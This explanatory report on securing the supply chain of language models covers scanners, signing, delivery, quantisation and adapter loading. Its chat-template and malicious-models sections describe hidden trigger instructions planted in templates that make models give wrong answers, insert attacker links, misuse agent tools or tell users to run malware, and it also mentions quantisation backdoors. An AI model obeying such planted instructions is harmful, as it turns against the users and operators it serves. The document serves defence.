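In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested ModelScan, Fickling and a scanner called ModelAudit on 170 artificial files. They grouped variants of the same file into families, which left 70 malicious families, 65 benign ones and 10 damaged ones with no right answer. ModelScan was correct every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135 families with a right answer (49.6%). It failed to finish scanning 48 of the 70 malicious families, so a pipeline that accepted every file ModelScan didn't flag would have let all 48 through.

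ModelAudit classified all 135 files and detected every malicious family, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 benign files. Adding the other two scanners changed neither result. Many of these warnings had some basis, since the benign files used custom objects that a cautious reviewer might want to see. But a reviewer who gets a warning about nearly every file will soon stop reading the warnings.

A clean scan result is weak evidence that a file is safe, partly because the scan may not have finished or even started. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a file of about 10 kilobytes that posed as a well-known language model and gave an attacker control of any machine that loaded it. The file had been on the Hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Each of the Hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet scanned it.

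Scanners can also miss pickle instructions because of how a file is packaged. PyTorch accepts these instructions inside several kinds of compressed or packaged file, and a scanner that unpacks the files differently may not find the instructions that PyTorch will run. Qin and colleagues included seven such files, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling couldn't scan any of them. Attackers can avoid the functions on a forbidden list, too. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

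Scanner warnings need to be interpreted almost as cautiously as clean results. The Hub had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", but manual inspection found nothing malicious in any of them. If one model in 10,000 were malicious, PickleScan's error rates would produce about 2,870 false alarms for each real attack. False alarms also make large totals hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) says that Protect AI, a company that scans the Hub, had reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by May 2026. Many of those files are probably harmless.

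### How a chat template can change the answers

Pickle scanners look for dangerous code, so they do little to detect a file that only gives the model bad instructions. The chat template is a good place for an attacker to put such instructions because it can add to the system message, where an operator sets the model's rules. Models learn to obey the system message above other text.

Suppose an attacker alters the insurer's template so that, whenever the latest message contains a certain phrase, the template adds a hidden instruction to recommend payment. The handler sees only the claim and the recommendation. Without the phrase, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so the model behaves identically. The insurer's tests therefore won't reveal the change unless a test claim contains the phrase.

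Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, using four inference engines (programs that run models). They changed fewer than ten lines of template code and left the weights alone. When the trigger phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, models included links chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, they measured no loss of quality.

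The researchers also tested AI agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, in 3,868 trial runs. The altered templates made agents misuse their tools, and none of the defences supplied with the two agent benchmarks stopped the attack. These defences check what users type and what the agent reads, but the hidden instruction comes from the model's own file. The attack depends on the model following instructions well, so models that do this better could be easier to exploit. Altered files that the researchers uploaded to the Hub passed every automated security scan.

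Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described the attack in July 2025, warns that a repository's web page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. The insurer should therefore extract the template from the file, rather than rely on the page, and compare it character by character with the one the base model's developer published.

Reviewing templates is practical because there aren't many of them. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across all 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hub. An organisation could keep a list of the few it has reviewed, identified by digest, and reject all others.

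### Five malicious models in November 2026

Until recently, most public evidence of altered templates came from laboratories. On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day.

An account named Mir2k had published two of the five malicious models. Both were "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. After the last matrix, each file contained a Windows program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. Mir2k uploaded them on November 22 and 24, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). On November 26, the account replaced both templates with new ones containing instructions for the model to start every answer with a command for the user to run. That command would extract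 and start the hidden program.

So a reviewer who read the templates on the day of upload would have missed the attack, and a user who pinned that day's commit would never have received the new templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies from before November 26 contain the hidden program but not the instruction that leads someone to start it.

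A second account, timdedid, had published the other three. A common phrase triggered instructions in their templates for AI agents to download and run a script. These models had 482 downloads, compared with 1,946 for Mir2k's.

The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because the Hub counts downloads rather than people, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the model, let alone the command. However, taking a model down doesn't remove the copies. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but one of the files was still available that day from Ollama's model library. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) compared the digests and confirmed that it was the same file.

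One detector found five, but the true number could be higher. *Canary*, a separate audit of GGUF models on the Hub, reported 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 models. The counts don't necessarily conflict, because the two projects may have used different definitions and the Hub's contents change daily. Neither count covers backdoors in the weights.

### A safe loading procedure

No single check covers all of these attacks, so the insurer needs several, in this order:

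1. Copy the model to an internal mirror, which is the company's own store of outside models. One isolated machine downloads a pinned commit, records the digests and runs a scanner. A warning stops the import until somebody has looked into it, but a clean result doesn't approve the model. Training jobs and servers then use the mirror and never contact the Hub. If the original was malicious, the mirror's copy is too, so the remaining steps still matter.

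2. Accept only allowed formats. Safetensors files can go through. A GGUF file can go through if nothing follows its last matrix and its template is on the approved list. The import job deletes pickle files, including any that sit beside a safetensors copy. It should identify formats by their contents, because anyone can rename a file.

3. Run no remote code. The insurer leaves `trust_remote_code` off, deletes Python files from the mirrored copy, and uses Transformers 5.17.0 or later. If a model can't work without its own code, an engineer reviews that code and adds it to the serving system, where it goes through the same checks as the company's other software.

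4. Convert models in isolation. If a model exists only as pickle, the insurer opens it in weights-only mode on a temporary virtual machine that has no passwords and no network connection, saves the weights as safetensors, and deletes the machine. The insurer can make its 4-bit copy in the same way from the developer's own weights, which avoids relying on a stranger's GGUF file. Malicious code that ran during conversion could have changed the numbers, so the new file still needs testing.

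5. Load the model with no network access. The server needs to exchange claims and recommendations with the claims software, but it has no reason to reach the internet. CVE-2026-4372 worked by downloading code during loading, so a blocked connection would have stopped it. Blocking outgoing traffic also makes it much harder to send stolen data out. Jeremy Powell, the security chief of the software company Sumo Logic, listed control of outgoing traffic among the "unglamorous" defences that now matter most, along with dividing up networks and looking after passwords and keys, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

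6. Give the account that loads the model the least privilege it can work with. It can read version 8's files but can't change them or anything else in the registry, and it holds no cloud keys or database passwords. Pluto Security's demonstration went looking for exactly those in the user's home folder. If every earlier step fails, the attacker can still see and alter the claims that pass through the server, but has no keys to the rest of the company's systems.

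## How can a server check that it loads the approved model?

The loading procedure stops a malicious file from taking over the insurer's server, but it doesn't check that the files are the ones the reviewer approved. An intruder in the registry could replace version 8's adapter and rewrite the digests in the manifest to match. If the manifest is signed, the server can detect the change, because the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the new manifest without the signing key.

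### Signing, step by step

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it works with any model format and treats a set of files as one unit. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. For version 8, the steps are:

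1. The signing program computes a digest of every file, including the adapter, the quantised base model, the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one takes the private key. The program then stores the manifest and signature together in one file, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.
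4. If the insurer signs through Sigstore, an open-source signing service, a log that nobody can quietly edit records the signature.
5. Before it loads the model, the server checks the signature, hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.
6. If anything doesn't match, the server refuses to start.

Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign models in the owner's name until somebody notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore instead uses a new key for each model. The training pipeline, or a person, first proves its identity through an existing account, such as one with GitHub or Google. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to the new key. The log stores the signature and certificate and returns a proof that they were recorded. The insurer keeps this proof with the model so that anyone can verify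 the signature long after the certificate has expired.

An insider who can log in under the company's identity still gets a valid signature, so Sigstore's developers overstate the protection when they write that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The log makes the signature visible, which helps only if somebody looks. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore tells signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

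The insurer's servers can't use the public service because they have no internet access. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) recommends ordinary keys or certificates for isolated networks. The insurer could also run a private copy of Sigstore. If it uses a key, it can keep the key in a hardware device that signs without revealing it, an option listed in *model-signing 1.1.1*, CERN's mirror of the signing tool's manual.

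### What a valid signature proves

A digest identifies the bytes and a signature shows who vouched for them, but neither shows that the model is safe or performs well. Mir2k, the account that published two of the malicious GGUF models in November, could have signed both, and the signatures would have been valid.

The server therefore needs a list of the identities whose signatures it accepts. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves the choice of identities to whoever uses the model, partly so that they can react quickly when an attacker compromises a supplier. The insurer's servers should accept only the identity used to approve releases. The training pipeline can also sign the adapter, which provides useful evidence of where it came from but doesn't show that anyone has reviewed it.

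A withdrawn model, such as version 5, keeps its genuine signature, so checking the signer's identity isn't enough to show that a model is approved. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed version or a different model signed by the same identity. The server can prevent this by also checking the model's name and version, or by requiring a specific manifest digest.

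The insurer's deployment job already writes version 8's manifest digest into the configuration, so version 5 would fail the digest check. But the server also needs to check the signature, because the job gets that digest from the registry. If an intruder had replaced the manifest there beforehand, the job would record the wrong digest, and only the missing signature would reveal the replacement.

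### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But an Nvidia security white paper describes complete coverage as an eventual goal, so customers can check for the "Signed" label on the version they want. IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore and calls the feature experimental. Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting the OMS specification, according to HiddenLayer, the security company that helped write it.

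Checking a model's signature is less automatic than signing the model, so a busy team could easily skip it. Nvidia's serving software, NIM, compares the checksums of the files it downloads but leaves the customer to check the signature. Under the instructions in Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer finds out which version of the model NIM uses, downloads that version, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, and runs a command to verify them.

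The procedure also has two weaknesses. First, it verifies a copy that the customer downloads to check, while NIM fetches its own copy. Second, the certificate comes from the same Nvidia service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace both. It would be safer to obtain the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user. Kubernetes is the standard software for running programs across many machines. It starts programs in small groups called pods, and each replica of the insurer's serving system would be one pod. Sigstore's add-on verifies the model before the pod starts and stops the pod from starting if the check fails. The first release was an alpha. It checked only models on storage already attached to the pod, and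 only if the pod had a particular label when Kubernetes created it, so a model could run unchecked if somebody forgot the label.

### Where the check has to sit

Kubernetes can inspect a request before it starts a pod, a step called admission. This works well for container images because the request identifies the image by its digest. The admission check verifies the signature on that digest, and Kubernetes then downloads exactly the bytes that match it.

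Models are usually downloaded separately, after the admission check, so the check can't verify their files. In KServe, a widely used open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, the request typically contains an address in a storage bucket or on the Hugging Face Hub. After admission, a small program called the storage initializer downloads whatever files are at that address. An admission check could look up the files' current digest, but the files might change before the download, so the program that downloads them has to check them against that digest.

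Kliukovkin's July 2026 study compares four ways to deliver a model in KServe. Three of them package the model in the OCI format that container registries use.

| Delivery path | What downloads the model | Copy stays on the machine | Admission can vouch for the bytes | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper container (modelcar) | Kubernetes | Yes | Yes | Available |
| Image volume (oci+native) | Kubernetes | Yes | Yes | Merged |
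| OCI download by the initializer (oci+fetch) | Storage initializer | No | No | Under review |
| Download from a bucket or hub | Storage initializer | No | No | Available, the usual choice |

An image volume, a Kubernetes feature proposed in *KEP-4639*, attaches an image to a pod as a folder of files. "Yes" in the fourth column applies only if the request specifies the image by digest. The common admission tools also need extra configuration before they check image volumes.

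On the oci+fetch path, the check has to happen in the initializer, which downloads the model after admission has finished. An operator might overlook this and assume that the path has the same protection as the two safer ones, because all three use the same packaging.

### How long delivery and checking take

Kliukovkin timed three of the four paths, leaving out the one still under review. The 14-gigabyte files are close in size to the insurer's full-precision base model, and the 140-gigabyte files are the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. A "later start" is when another replica starts on a machine that has already run the model.

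| Delivery path | First start, 14 GB | Later start, 14 GB | First start, 140 GB | Later start, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 7.4 min | 11.4 s | 76.4 min | 11.7 s |
| Helper container | 6.1 min | 15.2 s | 76.7 min | 15.8 s |
| Download from a bucket | 2.3 min | 2.1 min | 38.6 min | 40.7 min |

With an image volume of 140 gigabytes, a later start took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes to download everything again. The faster start helps when a storm brings in thousands of claims and the insurer needs more replicas at once.

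The first start is slower with an image because Kubernetes writes the package to disk and then unpacks it onto the same disk. Kliukovkin concludes that images take less time overall whenever a machine starts a model more than once. The figures narrowly support this at 140 gigabytes. At 14 gigabytes, the image's total time isn't lower until the fourth start, although the storage server's memory cache sped up loading from the bucket at that size.

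The absolute times depend heavily on the set-up. Everything ran on one machine with a fairly slow disk. The model was a tiny classifier padded with random data, so the times don't include loading a real language model onto a graphics processor. Kliukovkin also wrote the two new delivery paths, but has published the test code and raw data for others to check.

The study also measured how much time hashing adds to delivery. Hashing a 140-gigabyte file during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor can hash data much faster than the network and disk can supply it. Hashing afterwards added 53%, because the test machine had only 32 gigabytes of memory and had to read the whole file from disk again. For a 14-gigabyte file, hashing afterwards added 7%. These figures exclude the time needed to check the signature, which Kliukovkin hasn't measured but which doesn't grow with the size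 of the model.

So a server doesn't need to skip the check to save time, provided that the initializer hashes the bytes as they arrive. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe do this and also verify OMS signatures in the initializer. As of July 2026, the design was under discussion and KServe's maintainers hadn't merged it. They had already merged a feature that decrypts models in the initializer, so the proposal is a fairly natural extension.

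The proposal has a strict mode and a warning mode. In strict mode, the pod doesn't start after any failure, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could get past the check by deleting the signature. The drawback, which Kliukovkin openly accepts, is that the same attacker can stop new replicas from starting. Warning mode reports the problem but starts the pod anyway. It doesn't protect anything, but it helps a company find its unsigned models before it turns on strict mode.

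### Between the check and the use

Files checked during the download can still change before the model runs. In Kliukovkin's design, the verified files sit in a folder that the programs in the pod share. A malicious program in the same pod could alter them, and so could an employee with permission to run commands there. The model server gets read-only access, but the design relies on the company's other rules to keep everyone else out. If the server program crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes doesn't run the initializer again, so the server reloads the files without a new check.

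The weights also have to be copied from ordinary memory to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the GPU and the main processor, could change the weights after the main processor has checked them.

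*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) deals with part of this by hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. Ordinary hashing works through a file in order, which suits a GPU badly. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of about 8 kilobytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until one digest is left. The registry would have to store this digest as well, because it differs from the ordinary digest of the file.

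Hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on the main processor. Sentry's fastest general-purpose method was 11 to 269 times faster across the five models tested. It needed 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for the largest model, and signing took about 9 milliseconds. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA-3, a hash method that the main processor had no special circuits for. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30-fold. The largest model tested was also only a fifth the size of the insurer's.

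Hashing the weights on the GPU can't replace the check before loading, because a malicious pickle file would run its code when the loader opens it, before the weights reach the GPU.

An intruder with full control of the server could also disable the checking program and report success. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The processor signs a statement about the software it is running, using a key that the software can't read, and another machine can refuse to send claims until it has checked that statement. Spoczynski and Melara designed a system that would combine attestation with hashing on the GPU. Intel's existing technology covers the main processor, but extending it to the GPU depends on a feature that Spoczynski and Melara describe as still to come. They estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes minutes on a main processor and seconds on a GPU. The insurer's 4-bit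 copy is much smaller, so it has little to gain from faster hashing and would do better to restrict who can run commands in its pods.

### Files the signature leaves out

Some organisations sign only the weights because they think of the weights as the model. This leaves the chat template, tokenizer and configuration unprotected. An altered template of the kind Fogel and colleagues tested would pass such a check because the weights are unchanged. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the outputs of fifteen deployed models by altering the templates and configuration around them, without changing the weights.

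OMS can cover all these files, but only if the signer includes them and the server requires them to be included. IBM's instructions reasonably tell users to skip two items that Git uses for its own bookkeeping. A broader option makes the tool ignore any file that the manifest doesn't list. With that option, an attacker could add a file that the loader might load, such as a Python file or a second template, without changing any signed file. Nvidia's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which uses the same tool to check packages of instructions for AI agents, recommends strict verification for production releases.

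If the developer signed the base model and the insurer signed only the adapter, both signatures would remain valid even if a server paired the adapter with the wrong base model. Version 8's manifest should list the base model, the adapter and the file of serving settings together, so that one signature covers the combination the insurer tested.

### Quantised copies

A developer's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover the quantised copies that other people make from them. Whoever made a copy can sign it, but that signature shows only where the copy came from. A dishonest publisher could add a backdoor while quantising and still sign the result. To confirm that the copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the quantisation from the signed weights and get the same bytes.

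In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026), Liu and Tsai reported how often publishers give outsiders enough information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub and dropped two without GGUF weights. In the other 198, they looked for the source weights, the version of the quantising software, any calibration file (a record of which weights matter most) and details of the build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor.

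None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information. This was partly inevitable, because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Nineteen of the publishers' written descriptions gave the software version, but none named the compiler or processor type. In 148 of the repositories, only the record of software and environment was missing.

The zero describes the records, but many of the files could still be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files, an 8-bit and a 4-bit copy from each of four repositories by the same publisher. The published descriptions alone were enough to rebuild one. They then supplied two missing settings, the precision of each matrix and a compiler setting that affects rounding. A "4-bit" model often keeps some matrices at higher precision, so the name doesn't determine the precision of each one, though the published file contains this information.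 With both settings, they rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the type in most servers, and five on Arm processors. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the software, which adapts itself to the processor that compiles it.

The rounding setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.13 is 1.2543, which rounds to 1.25. Adding 0.003 gives 1.253, which also rounds to 1.25. If the processor rounds only at the end, the total is 1.2573, which rounds to 1.26. Quantising software makes many such calculations to choose the scale for each group of weights, and a tiny difference can lead to a different scale, which changes the stored numbers.

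One compiler option makes the processor always round twice. With it, x86 and Arm machines produced identical files in all four formats that Liu and Tsai tested on a recent version. The measured loss of quality was 0.06% on one model, too small to distinguish from chance. But llama.cpp, the main program for making GGUF files, didn't use the option by default, and a proposal to change this was still open in September 2026.

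Liu and Tsai recomputed a calibration file from the same weights and text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. Quantising with their version changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights. A publisher therefore has to release the original calibration file and include its digest in the manifest.

Requiring an exact match catches small malicious changes that a check for a near match could miss. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could have moved about 2 million weights by one step each without exceeding the differences that legitimate rebuilds on different machines produce. Liu and Tsai also made small changes to the numbers that represent a single word. The changes all stayed below the thresholds of the statistical tests, but the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

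Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into it, and that independent rebuilders should publish their results in a public log. The insurer can do most of this privately. It makes its own 4-bit copy, so it can record the software version, the compiler settings, the precision of each matrix, and the digests of the source weights and any calibration file. A second machine can then rebuild the copy before the reviewer signs.

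An exact rebuild still can't reveal a problem in the source weights. Researchers have built full-precision models that behave normally until somebody quantises them, and rebuilding from such a model would reproduce the harmful copy byte for byte. The insurer therefore has to run its release tests on the 4-bit copy and record the scores against that copy's digest.

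## How are adapters loaded into a running server?

The insurer can merge its adapter into the base model before release by computing W + (α/r)BA once for each adapted matrix and saving the result as an ordinary model. Alternatively, it can keep the adapter separate, and the server then adds the correction every time it answers a request. The two methods give the same result, apart from small rounding differences.

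| | Merged | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for ten versions, at 16 bits | 160 GB | About 16.2 GB |
| Speed | No extra work per request | A little extra work per request |
| Version tracking | One set of weights, one digest | Base, adapter and adapter configuration must all match |
| Rollback | Load another full model | Load another 17 MB file |

The extra work is small because the server never computes BA. For an input x, it computes Wx as usual, multiplies x by A to get 16 numbers, and multiplies those by B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that adds 131,072 multiplications to nearly 17 million. The extra steps still take time, and Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) found in *S-LoRA* that merging was faster with a single adapter. With more than two, merging was slower because the server kept stopping to switch between them.

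Once the insurer has merged an adapter, nobody can pair it with the wrong base, but the registry has to record which base and adapter were used because the merged weights don't show this. Merging can also be hard to undo. Hugging Face's *LoRA* describes one command that discards the adapter after merging and another that keeps it so that the software can subtract it later. Rounding may leave small differences after the subtraction, so reloading the original files is safer. Some quantised models can't be merged with an adapter, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*. For those models, the insurer would have to merge at full precision and then make and test a new 4-bit copy for every version.

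Merging is simpler for a single assistant that rarely changes. The insurer wants to add adapters for motor and travel claims, so it keeps its adapters separate from the base model.

### One base model, thousands of adapters

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a GPU can process many requests at once with little extra time per step. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that going from one short request to 32 lengthened each step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds. This normally requires all the requests to use the same model, so a server full of merged models would lose most of the benefit.

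Punica multiplies all the inputs by the base weights in one batch, then groups the requests by adapter and adds each group's correction. Chen and colleagues report 12 times the throughput of existing systems, with 2 milliseconds of added latency per token.

S-LoRA, published soon afterwards, works in a similar way, but it also stores every adapter in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need. On one 80-gigabyte GPU with a 7-billion-parameter base model, it handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A server running a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 requests a second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. The traffic was artificial and the hardware is now old, but the small drop from five adapters to 2,000 explains why the method spread.

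### What happens to a request

Suppose the insurer runs its adapters on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, and has turned on loading at run time. A travel claim arrives just after a restart:

1. **Find the adapter.** The request gives the name "travel-claims" in the field that normally holds a model's name. If vLLM has already loaded that adapter, it goes straight to step 4.
2. **Fetch it.** A plugin called a resolver looks for a folder with that name in a directory the operator chose. Other resolvers can download adapters from cloud storage or the Hugging Face Hub.
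3. **Check compatibility.** The resolver reads the adapter's configuration and checks that it describes a LoRA adapter for the server's base model, according to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*. The rank must also be within the server's limit.
4. **Move it to the GPU.** Chen and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds to copy an adapter from main memory, during which the GPU can continue with other requests.
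5. **Compute the answer.** The GPU does the base calculation for the whole batch and adds the travel correction only to the travel requests.
6. **Evict it.** The adapter stays available for later requests, but the server can remove it from the GPU to make room. S-LoRA looks at the queue to predict which adapters the next batch will need, and fetches them early.

The compatibility check is fairly shallow, and some settings are not checked. For certain models with many specialised sub-networks, vLLM lets the operator specify how an adapter's numbers are arranged. If this setting is wrong, the adapter loads without an error and the model produces garbage, according to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*.

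### Loading becomes a way to change production

Anyone who can add an adapter to a running server can change production without touching the registry. In vLLM, adding one takes a single request containing a name and a file path. The `load_inplace` option replaces an adapter under its existing name, which is useful when a training job updates the adapter continually. If somebody used it on "travel-claims", customers would get a different model while the registry's alias and the digest in the deployment configuration stayed the same.

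vLLM leaves this feature off by default. To enable it, an operator has to start the server with LoRA support and set `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to true. vLLM's *Security* warns that loading at run time "is not a secure operation", and the adapter documentation advises against using it in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

The server can require an API key for loading, but ordinary requests use the same key, so an application that needs it to submit claims could also load an adapter. vLLM's guidance is to restrict loading and unloading to trusted administrators, either through network rules or with a reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of the server and forwards only permitted requests. The proxy should also block `/update_weights`, which can change the model's weights without a key, even if the operator has set one.

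With a resolver, anyone who can write to the adapter directory can effectively deploy an adapter. An attacker can put a folder there and send an ordinary request that names it, without needing the loading command.

Companies with many adapters will probably turn the feature on anyway, because their tools depend on it. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, which describes a system for managing adapters on Kubernetes, lists the same vLLM setting as a prerequisite. Dynamo can also add and remove adapters without a restart, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*.

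The insurer has only three adapters, so it can name them all when the server starts, leave run-time loading off, and release new versions through a normal deployment. A company with thousands needs a dedicated loading program that checks each signed manifest before loading and gives every version a new name instead of replacing one in place. The program should also give the server the exact bytes it checked. If it gives the server only the file's path, somebody can swap the file after the check and before the server loads it, as Li, Ma and Yan (2026) point out in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. Their loader keeps the checked bytes in memory and passes them directly to the program that runs the model.

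### Customers who share a base model

Suppose a software company hosts assistants for the insurer and two competitors on one base model. Each request selects an adapter by name, and vLLM's API key doesn't limit which names a client may use, so a competitor could send claims to the insurer's adapter. It could also request the model list, which includes every adapter's name and file location. The `/invocations` endpoint answers requests without a key. The software company therefore has to put its own login system in front of vLLM and decide which adapters each customer may use.

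Customers' prompts can leak through timing. vLLM keeps its intermediate results for text it has processed and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Reuse makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner, so an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt began and test the guess by timing the response. In research that vLLM cites, timing distinguished cached from uncached text almost perfectly when the shared beginning was only eight tokens long.

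According to vLLM's *prefix caching*, the server reuses a result only if the request uses the same adapter. This separates the insurer from competitors with their own adapters, but two customers who use the same adapter, or the plain base model, can still spy on each other. To prevent this, the host can attach a long random secret, called a "cache salt", to each customer's requests so that only requests with the same secret share results. The salt is off by default and makes the cache less useful. It also doesn't stop attacks on the hardware's own caches, which *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists as a separate risk.

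Some systems save memory by storing one component that all the adapters share, plus a small remainder for each customer. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that this may weaken isolation if the shared component is computed from customers' private adapters. Adding or removing a customer also means recomputing that component, which could slightly change everyone else's model. The paper's method trains the shared component only on the provider's public data.

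A customer who needs stronger isolation can avoid sharing altogether. Li and colleagues put one base model and one adapter in a virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator can't read. The adapter's owner and the client each verify the machine before sending it any secrets. The main drawback is that the system is slow, because it runs on an ordinary processor. An 8-billion-parameter model took 15.1 seconds per answer, compared with 0.41 seconds on a GPU with similar protection.

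### An adapter on the wrong base

Suppose the developer of the insurer's base model publishes a revised version under the same name. The import job copies it to the mirror, and the next server to start loads it with version 8's adapter. The adapter still fits and the name in its configuration matches, so nothing reports an error. Hugging Face's adapter format has a field for the base model's revision, but it is empty in both examples in the documentation.

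In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the base further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order. After each stage, they attached the original adapter and gave the model a broad knowledge test. The model always did worse than the original base with the adapter, but better than the updated base without it. This makes the mistake hard to notice, since the insurer's assistant would still seem to work.

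The amount of extra training didn't predict the damage. The adapter did best on the last of the four bases, which had the longest extra training, possibly because the news it was trained on resembles the original training data. So the insurer can't assume that a small update is safe, and the server should refuse any base whose digest differs from the one in version 8's lockfile.

Retraining is the safe option. It is easy for three adapters but takes a lot of compute for thousands. Xu and colleagues calculate that, at four GPU-hours each, retraining 2,000 adapters would take 8,000 GPU-hours after every base model update. Their method starts from the old adapter and the changes in the base model, and reaches the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested.

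A new generation of base model is less likely to cause a silent failure. In one upgrade that *Heirloom* (2026) examines, the new model has fewer layers, most of them of a different type, and numbers its vocabulary differently. The old adapter doesn't fit, so the mistake should be obvious.

An adapter can also cause a server to load the wrong base model. Hugging Face's Transformers library reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration and loads that model automatically. Someone who edits the name could make a server fetch a different base model, unless the server can reach only the internal mirror.

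### The same weights at twice the strength

Version 8 has a rank of 16 and an α of 16, so the scale α/r is 1. An engineer changes α to 32 in the adapter's configuration, which raises the scale to 2 and doubles the adapter's correction to every weight it modifies. If a base weight is 0.50 and the unscaled correction is 0.02, the model now uses 0.54 instead of 0.52.

The weight file's digest doesn't change, because α is in `adapter_config.json`. Other small edits to that configuration file have similar effects:

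| Edit to version 8's configuration | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 16) | 1 | The model the insurer tested |
| α = 32 | 2 | Twice the correction |
| `use_rslora` turned on | 4 | Four times the correction |
| α = 0 | 0 | The base model, as if there were no adapter |

The third edit changes the formula from α/r to α/√r, which gives 4 when α and r are both 16. Li and colleagues tried the last edit on two models, and the outputs matched those with the adapter turned off, token for token.

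A reviewer could easily miss the change to 32, because AWS describes an α of twice the rank as typical and many adapters work well with it. But version 8 was trained at a scale of 1. The effect of doubling its corrections is hard to predict, because each layer's output feeds into the next. The assistant might send far more claims to an investigator or start writing nonsense. Even if some answers improved, the insurer would be running a model that nobody had tested.

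A signed manifest that covers the configuration file will reveal the edit. Li and colleagues' loader also compares the rank and scale with agreed values before attaching the adapter. Merging the adapter into the base weights before release removes this risk, because the scale is then part of the weights and later edits to α have no effect.

Start-up options can have a similar effect without changing any file. vLLM's `--lora-target-modules` limits which parts of the model receive the correction, so a server started with the wrong list would apply only part of the adapter. The insurer should put these options in the serving settings file that the manifest covers.

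### When the provider keeps the weights

With hosted fine-tuning, a company uploads examples, and a provider trains the model and runs it on its own servers. The company gets a model name to use in its requests. It can do little more than upload data and observe the output, which is all an attacker in the same position can do, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

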